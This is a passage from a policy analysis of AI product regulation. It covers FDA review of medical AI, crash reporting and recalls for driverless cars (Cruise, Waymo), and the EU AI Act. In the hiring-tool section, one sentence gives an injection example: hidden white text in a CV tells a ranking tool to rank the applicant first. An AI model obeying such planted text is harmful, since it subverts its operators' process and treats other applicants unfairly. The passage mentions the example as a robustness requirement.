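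Such plans remain uncommon. IntuitionLabs cites an industry count of 295 AI clearances in 2025, of which 30 (10.2%) included a plan. The count is lower than the FDA's 335 for the same year because the analysts used their own method. Most AI devices on the market are still locked, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI.

A change-control plan works for the scanner because the same test makes sense before and after the change, and someone can define a good result in advance. Doing that would be much harder for an update that gave the software new abilities. This limit would matter just as much if regulators made change control a general duty for AI.

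Performance can also fall when the software stays the same, since a hospital may start treating older patients or change its scanner settings. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, because it isn't a reportable event. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI device software isn't binding, but it discusses monitoring plans to detect such shifts, according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

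### How well review predicts performance

There is little evidence on whether most AI devices help patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and 12 had posted results. Three had evaluations of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

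The figure of three is a slightly unfair measure of the FDA's work. A search can miss a trial whose registration doesn't name the device, and nobody would run a mortality trial for software that only sharpens an image. The shortage of simpler evidence is harder to excuse. In a study of 903 AI devices reported by RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff, almost a quarter of the submissions stated that the maker had done no clinical performance study.

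Recalls give a rough picture of what happens to AI devices after approval. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. Of these, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement and 44 involved lost or delayed function. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which suggests that some recalls had little to do with AI. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices as a whole.

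Lee and colleagues found that devices whose public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty. At that ratio, a 4% chance of recall would become about 10%.

Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on stored data and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial. The type of validation seemed to matter little. The higher average for devices with no reported validation is consistent with the explanation that makers who test more find more faults before sale. But it is an association among only 60 recalled devices, and "no reported validation" can mean that the maker tested the device and the summary left it out.

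Company type had an even larger association with recalls. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, and these companies accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Large companies also sell more units and have more staff to find faults, so a small firm may have no recalls only because nobody has noticed the faults in its devices. Software that misses a few more tumours each year may never be recalled, because a recall requires somebody to detect the fault and act on it.

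Lee and colleagues propose requiring prospective tests, or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second idea seems more promising for AI because it would use evidence from the hospitals where the software runs.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of medical AI in ordinary use involved a product that the FDA had not reviewed. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes from data already in the patient's record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, while Epic kept the details proprietary.

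*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. Yet it flagged 18% of all stays, and only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, the group it could have helped most.

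The study also measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. Epic's documents reported between 76% and 83%, but the Michigan study found 63%.

A later Michigan study (Kamran et al., 2024) suggests one reason for the gap. The same measure was 87% with predictions from the entire hospital stay, 62% with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so it looked accurate in retrospect but gave them little new information in time to help.

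STAT News reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. In April 2024 the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through its De Novo pathway. Hospitals could then choose between that tool and Epic's, which the FDA had never reviewed.

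FDA review might not have caught the problem, because the model's performance would have looked respectable if Epic had submitted the results in its own documents. The agency now says that test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data, which would have helped. But the Michigan researchers also had records of how the model performed in a hospital that was already using it, which a reviewer of an application usually lacks.

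### Software outside review

Epic could sell the model without a review partly because of a law from 2016. Congress excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional decide what to do, from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge.
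- It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A proprietary sepsis score does not easily meet the last condition, because a doctor can see the score but not how the model calculated it. In its September 2022 guidance, the FDA gave a sepsis alert as an example of software that is a device. The agency relaxed the guidance in January 2026, saying it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

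Other software goes unreviewed because the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for low-risk functions, or because the software is a "general wellness" product, such as an app that encourages sleep. At an FDA advisory committee meeting on mental health technology in November 2025, experts asked for a clearer boundary between medical devices and wellness products, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI*.

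The legal definition of a device also depends on intended use. Software that a company sells for diagnosing disease is a device unless an exclusion applies. A general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms usually isn't, even though it may give many more medical answers than any authorised product. The same model could therefore need clearance in a hospital application but not in a general chatbot.

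### Generative AI

The FDA has no separate route for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that by September 2026 the agency had authorised no device that used it. In June 2026, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* reported that First Read, Aidoc's tool for drafting chest X-ray reports, had received a breakthrough device designation, which brings priority review but does not allow Aidoc to sell the tool.

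On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency stressed that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Outsiders can infer the agency's direction mainly from the questions it asks in the paper.

The FDA's discussion paper would grade risk along two dimensions, as the law firm Covington explains in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One is what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. A tool that summarises a patient's allergies would rank low on the first but perhaps high on the second, because a patient could die if the summary omitted an allergy. Testing could then increase with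 the risk, from benchmarks to confirmation in clinical use. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each level would need, or how the levels match the three existing device classes. The agency also hasn't said which generative products are devices.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards. That may be reasonable for software that answers open-ended questions, but the monitoring would have to detect a gradual decline in performance, which the current reporting system doesn't do.

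Many companies will build medical products on a general AI model from another firm. In the paper, the FDA says the company selling the finished device must evaluate it, whatever tests the supplier has run. A supplier could voluntarily file information about its model with the agency, and device makers could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

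This arrangement leaves a gap in the change-control plan, which assumes that the maker decides when its software changes. A supplier may update its model on its own schedule, and the device maker might learn of the change only when the answers start to differ. The FDA has asked whether contracts or technical controls could solve this. A contract could require the supplier to keep an old version available until the device maker has finished its tests, though a small company may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with competing advice on how to regulate these devices.

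## Driverless cars, incident reporting and recalls

No American authority has to approve the safety of a new car model before dealers sell it. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars and order recalls later. The European Union and many other places require type approval before sale. Regulators designed both systems for cars with human drivers and now have to apply them to driverless cars, whose safety depends mainly on how well they drive.

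### Two ways onto the road

American federal standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. An electric car fitted with sensors and driving software from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can meet all of them because it still has a steering wheel and pedals. No federal standard requires a test of how the software drives.

In the first half of 2026 NHTSA mostly worked on removing requirements that make no sense without a driver. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) lists proposals to exempt vehicles without manual controls from the rules on gear displays, wipers and windscreen defoggers. Another proposal would drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in such vehicles but keep the stopping-distance test. NHTSA noted that whether the software brakes at the right moment is "an independent question". In June the agency withdrew AV STEP, a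 proposed voluntary programme for driverless vehicles, after industry comments suggested that few companies would join and safety groups objected that a voluntary scheme was too weak. The SELF DRIVE Act would direct NHTSA to write rules on the safety of automated driving, but Congress had not passed it by midyear.

States decide whether driverless cars may drive on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. It can restrict or suspend any of them. Other states require much less.

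A United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026. One is a regulation for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries like the United States, whose delegation voted for it. It has no force there unless NHTSA turns it into a US rule.

The type-approval regulation isn't in force yet either. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the participating countries six months to object, so the regulation will take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of those countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month.

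According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, the draft Global Technical Regulation would require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, a set of company procedures that covers the vehicle from development to service on the road, with internal and independent audits. The manufacturer would also have to write a safety case for the driving system and state its operational domain, including the types of road, speeds, weather and lighting.

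A company that wants its cars to use freeways should include a lane closed for night work in its list of hazards. It could simulate thousands of versions of the closure with different cone layouts, lighting and traffic, stage some of them on a test track, and compare the results with real closures. The authority would judge whether the simulator is believable and could demand a demonstration or more tests. Once the cars were in service, the company would have to monitor them, report safety-relevant occurrences and use what it learned to update its list of hazards. The cars would also carry a recorder for safety data.

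The draft says that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but gives no failure rate that an authority could test. Japan's representative explained that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting records published by GlobalAutoRegs. The forum also wants the system to drive at least as well as a competent human, but leaves the company and the authority to work out how to measure that. This flexibility would make the text hard to adopt in the United States, where federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the text into its regulations.

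### What companies must report after a crash

NHTSA can't approve or refuse a driving system in advance, so it depends heavily on learning about problems early. In 2021 it issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) puts the current number at 106 companies, which make or operate automated vehicles or their equipment. The order covers driverless systems and "level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and brake but needs a person to keep watching the road. A company must report a crash if the system was on during the crash or at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

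| What happened | Driverless system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle had to be towed away | Within five days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage only, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car hit something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

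The five days start when the company hears about the crash, even if the news comes from a press article or a lawsuit and the company hasn't verified it. Under the 30-second rule, a company can't avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that its software handed control back just before the impact. Neither rule requires a prior finding that the software was at fault.

NHTSA amended the order in April 2025 to reduce the paperwork. It abolished a one-day deadline for some reports and introduced the $1,000 threshold, which excludes many cases where another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi. A company no longer has to report a crash that another company has reported, unless it has different information, and companies don't have to file a monthly report confirming that they had no crashes. NHTSA still expects about 5,400 reports a year on driverless systems and 3,700 on driver assistance, each taking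 roughly two hours.

These reports can lead to investigations. In May 2026 NHTSA opened one into the robotaxi developer Avride after reviewing its crash reports and video of several incidents in Texas. The agency identified behaviours to examine, such as how the cars changed lanes and responded to objects partly blocking the road.

The order doesn't cover near misses or collect the number of miles driven, and both gaps matter for what happened later in 2026. NHTSA left out near misses because it decided that collecting them would cost companies too much. Without mileage, the public database shows how many crashes a company reported but not whether that number is high. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

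NHTSA also declined in 2026 to require independent verification of the reports. It says it compares them with police reports, press coverage and complaints, and investigates when necessary.

### Cruise's account of a crash

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

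Cruise staff met the California DMV the next day. The DMV said Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Lawyers hired by Cruise to review the affair found that staff had meant to play the whole video, but that internet problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing all of it. Employees who knew about the dragging didn't mention it. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA under the General Order.

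The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. It later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

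The initial failure was serious, but Cruise could change the software. Its incomplete account did more to end the business, because a permit system depends on the regulator trusting what the company tells it. Cruise would also have struggled to keep the facts secret, since a woman had been injured, emergency crews had attended, and other agencies had seen the video.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on California freeways without paying passengers. In April and May 2026, some of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving and in June recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

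The problem recurred after the cars returned to freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recall documents in which Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. That week, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

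The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways from 11 November. It found an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated incursions into zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The DMV noted that these incursions came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban applies to both Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), and remains until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

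Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, which were the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars kept working on city streets. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company planned to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that vehicles have a safety defect which the company must remedy, not necessarily in a garage. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent remedy and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerned officers directing traffic by hand. In one collision, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view.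 Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

A carmaker that has to call vehicles into a workshop could not repair an entire fleet that fast. But an update can reach every car without fixing the problem. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that fix had failed, because most of the violations it was examining happened after the update. The freeway closures were another case in which Waymo took corrective action and the same kind of error continued.

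According to Waymo, nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and the cars hit nothing. The General Order therefore wouldn't have required the company to report them, even though they led to the year's strictest action against Waymo. Police, construction crews and passing drivers could see a car where it shouldn't have been, and one driver's video spread widely. The UN text's duty to monitor safety-relevant occurrences could cover such cases before anyone films them.

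It's less clear that type approval would have prevented these incidents. A reviewer might have asked how the car recognises a closed ramp, but Waymo had years of freeway driving to offer as evidence. Waymo also had the May incidents to learn from, and its cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn.

### 82% fewer injury crashes

Waymo could point to a good overall safety record at the time. In September 2026 it published an analysis of 271 million driverless miles, through June. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as saying its system was "involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes", a reduction of 82% compared with human drivers.

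If 841 fewer injury crashes is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 over the same distance (3.8 per million miles), compared with about 185 for Waymo's cars (0.7 per million miles).

The 185 are actual crashes, but the 1,026 is an estimate. In earlier papers using this method, Waymo's researchers counted its crashes from the reports it files under the General Order. They estimated the human crash rate from police-recorded crashes and traffic volumes in the same counties, limiting the comparison to similar vehicles and roads and giving more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human rate because people don't report every injury crash to the police, whereas a robotaxi company must report even minor ones. These adjustments are reasonable, but Waymo chose them to evaluate its own product.

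With about 185 crashes, random variation would move the reduction only between roughly 79% and 85%. An error in Waymo's estimate for human drivers could matter more, but if that estimate were 25% too high, the reduction would still be about 77%. The estimate would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear.

Outside researchers have also found an advantage, though a smaller one. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The study covers fewer miles and probably counts different kinds of crash, so the gap between 68% and 82% doesn't show that Waymo exaggerated. Waymo's advantage also seems to vary by city,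 since CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was more sceptical and pointed out that crash data on driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. NHTSA could make this somewhat easier by collecting mileage.

The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary injury crashes is therefore strong, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause about three over 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the 3/n rule from aircraft testing would give an upper limit of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes, which is encouraging but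 less certain because serious crashes are rarer than ordinary injury crashes.

The average can also hide a specific weakness. Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be a serious danger to a crew repairing a freeway at night. Waymo probably drove most of the 271 million miles on city streets, and an incursion that hits nobody adds no crash to the total. The cars also share software, so a flaw in how it reads a row of cones would be present in thousands of cars at once rather than confined to one driver. A new version can also introduce a flaw that older versions didn't have.

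### Would this work for a chatbot or an agent?

Regulators could act on Waymo within days largely because the miles its cars drive can be counted, other people can see a crash, and the company can change the software in every vehicle. These conditions hold to different degrees for a chatbot, or for an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as booking travel or changing files).

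A developer that runs a model on its own computers can easily count every conversation or task, but this total is less informative than a total of miles driven. A conversation about mixing medicines may carry much more risk than one about a recipe, which carries almost none, so a low rate of harm per conversation could just mean that many conversations were about recipes. There is also no database, like police crash records, of how often human advisers give comparably bad answers. A developer could count only conversations about medicines, but someone would have to sort through all the conversations to find them, which raises privacy problems.

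Harm from a chatbot is much harder to detect than harm from a car. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a drug may never connect it with a chatbot's answer from the week before, and their doctor may not either. NHTSA's 30-second rule works because a crash closely follows the driving that caused it, and there is no obvious equivalent for advice. An agent that deletes a company's files or sends money to the wrong account is more like a car, since it leaves a record and often an angry victim. But the developer may hold the most detailed record. If it gave an incomplete account, as Cruise did, there might be no injured pedestrian or video to contradict it. The incident-reporting duties that some states now impose on frontier developers are therefore harder to enforce than the duty to report a crash.

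Developers can correct a hosted model for all its users at once, as Waymo does with its cars, but they can't correct a model whose weights people have downloaded, because those copies run on computers the developers don't control. Even for a hosted model, the school-bus inquiry suggests that developers shouldn't assume an update has fixed the problem. Somebody has to check whether the behaviour stopped, which is easier for cars passing school buses than for bad advice given in private conversations.

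California also had the option of banning the cars from freeways while leaving the city service running. Freeway driving is easy to recognise, so such a ban is clear. Regulators could restrict an AI agent in a similar way if its developer can block it from making payments or using the open internet. A ban on medical advice from a chatbot would be harder to enforce, because software would have to recognise every medical question, including those that users phrase as something else.

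## The EU AI Act as product-safety law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates software with the kind of law that already governs toys. The maker of a high-risk AI system must assess its dangers, test it, keep a technical file, declare that it complies and give it a CE mark. National authorities can then demand the file and order corrections. The main novelty is that makers must also protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. There is no test for these rights equivalent to the small-parts cylinder, which shows whether a piece of a toy is small enough to choke a child.

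The Act mostly regulates what people use AI for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and apps that create fake nude images of real people. For some systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and most systems have no specific duties. The product-style duties apply to a high-risk group between the banned practices and these lightly regulated systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

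### Which systems are high-risk

One route into the high-risk group is through products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. AI in such a product is high-risk if the product's law requires an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The language model in the talking bear would therefore count only if a malfunction could endanger a child and toy law required an outside body to assess the bear. Aircraft and cars are largely exempt from the Act, but the EU must take its requirements into account when writing rules for those sectors, which is why EASA's proposal on aviation AI responds to the Act.

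An AI system can also be classed as high-risk if its use is on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task such as converting CVs to a common format. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates them from their personal data. Software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants therefore cannot be exempt. A company that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database.

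### Designing and testing a hiring tool

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out the company's duties. They begin with risk management, which continues as long as the system is in use. The company must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. For example, the tool might rank applicants lower if they took time off to raise children, or a recruiter might use a version built for warehouse jobs to choose nurses. The company must remove such risks through design where technically feasible, reduce the others, and tell employers what remains. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", initially by the company.

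The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. If the company trains the tool on ten years of one retailer's hiring decisions, the tool will probably learn any bias in those decisions, so the company must look for bias and correct it. Finding and correcting bias can require sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally protects. The Act lets the company use such information if no other data, including synthetic data, would be enough, but the company must delete it afterwards.

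Before sale, the company must test the tool against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set in advance. Suppose the tool shortlists 120 of the 400 qualified men in the test data (30%) and 96 of the 400 qualified women (24%), so the women's rate is 0.8 times the men's. A company that had required a ratio of at least 0.9 would have to fix the tool, but one that had required 0.75 could pass it. The Act requires only that the threshold be appropriate for the tool's purpose and doesn't specify a number, although discrimination law still applies. Makers of medical AI also propose their own pass marks for later updates, but the FDA reviews those before authorising a change-control plan.

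The tool must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the company states in the instructions, and must withstand errors and attacks, such as an applicant hiding white text in a CV that tells the tool to rank them first. If the tool keeps learning after sale, the company must guard against feedback loops. For example, employers might hire the men the tool ranks highly, and the tool might then treat those hires as evidence that men are better candidates.

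The Act requires the company to design the tool so that people can oversee it. A recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, reject its ranking and stop it. The company must also help recruiters stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The employer must assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it. Oversight may be difficult in practice, because an employer with 500 applications probably bought the tool so that its recruiters wouldn't have to read them all.

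The tool must automatically log relevant events. The company and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, which could be too short for an applicant who only later suspects discrimination.

All this goes into the technical file, whose contents the Act lists in Annex IV. The file describes the tool's purpose, design choices, training data, test results, expected accuracy for particular groups, oversight measures and risk management. It also contains any changes the company has already planned and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. The company keeps the file for ten years, as a toymaker does. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

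The company also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data and incident reporting, with specific responsibilities assigned to managers and staff. The Act therefore largely regulates the company and its processes. An inspector can more easily check whether the company set and met a threshold than whether the tool treats applicants fairly.

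### When the maker may assess itself

The maker of a hiring tool carries out its own conformity assessment, and no outsider has to read the technical file before sale. The maker checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, that the technical file shows the tool meets the requirements, and that its development process matches the file. It then signs a declaration, adds a digital CE mark, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database.

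| Type of AI | Who assesses it before sale | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric uses, such as remote face recognition | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or official specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |
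| General-purpose models | Nobody; the EU supervises them after release | 2 August 2025 |

The maker of a biometric system needs a notified body to assess the system if no suitable standard or specification exists, or if the maker has applied only part of one. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority does the assessment instead.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, then monitors the quality system. The body can request more tests and, if other methods are not enough, examine the trained model. A certificate for a listed use lasts up to four years, after which the body must reassess the system.

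### After the sale

Once employers are using the tool, the company must collect and review evidence about how it performs. If the company finds that the tool doesn't comply, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool. It must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Such incidents include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count.

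Such an incident is much harder to notice than a car crash. A rejected applicant has no way of knowing how the tool ranked everyone else. Detecting the problem requires comparing many decisions, and the company and the employer hold most of the data. The Act requires employers to monitor the tool, to suspend it if they suspect a serious risk, and to tell applicants that they are using it, which at least allows applicants to complain.

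A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if it alters the tool's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the company did not plan for it in the original assessment. The company could plan to retrain the tool every three months on new CVs, describe in the file how it will test each version, and release those versions without a new assessment. If it later added a feature that scored recorded interviews, it would probably need a new assessment. Planning changes in advance resembles the FDA's change-control plan, except that no regulator approves the plan for a hiring tool. The company writes the plan, assesses it and decides whether a later change falls within it.

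Responsibility can also move to the employer. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants becomes its legal provider and takes on the maker's duties. The original supplier must then provide documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. But the supplier can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignores this restriction would still have the provider's duties, but would lack much of the information needed to meet them.

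### Harmonised standards and their delay

The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data but doesn't specify what an engineer should measure. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, write them at the Commission's request. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that its system meets the requirements without the benefit of that presumption.

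The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a revised one of August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management systems, while the rest were still in development. That standard can help a company organise its work, but it doesn't specify how accurate a ranking tool should be. A published standard creates the legal presumption only once its citation appears in the Official Journal.

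The Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect if the standards bodies fail to deliver and no standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. These specifications were also late. The European Parliament and Council used *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to postpone the high-risk duties, citing the missing standards and specifications and delays in setting up national authorities. They argued that applying the duties on time would have significantly increased costs.

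Parliament voted for the postponement on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, did so on 29 June. The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before many of the duties were due to start. The duties for listed uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The first of these dates falls more than four and a half years after the request for standards, which is a long time given how fast AI develops.

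The new dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if the standards aren't ready. In that case, a hiring company could still assess its own system, but without a presumption of conformity. The maker of a biometric system would have to pay a notified body to do the assessment.

The postponement also affects tools already on sale when the duties start. A company that has lawfully sold even one copy by then can generally keep selling the tool without complying until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for years. Most software changes too often for the exemption to last, but the rule gives companies a reason to launch early and perhaps to put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

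### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. A developer must document how it trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements.

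Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would take ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, about 29 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold that it considers equally capable. The amount of computation is a rough measure of danger, especially as developers learn to train better models with less of it, but anyone with the training records can calculate it before the model is finished.

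The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does not need a certificate or anyone's permission to release the model.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, test for risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

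The Code also requires evaluations by qualified, independent outsiders, with two exceptions. A developer can skip them if it shows that the new model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. That exception is understandable because few organisations can do this work, but it means that a shortage of evaluators leads to less outside testing, whereas a shortage of notified bodies would delay a biometric system's release.

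Signing the Code gives a developer a recognised way to show compliance, but no legal presumption that it complies. Only harmonised standards or common specifications can create that presumption. According to the European Parliament, as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

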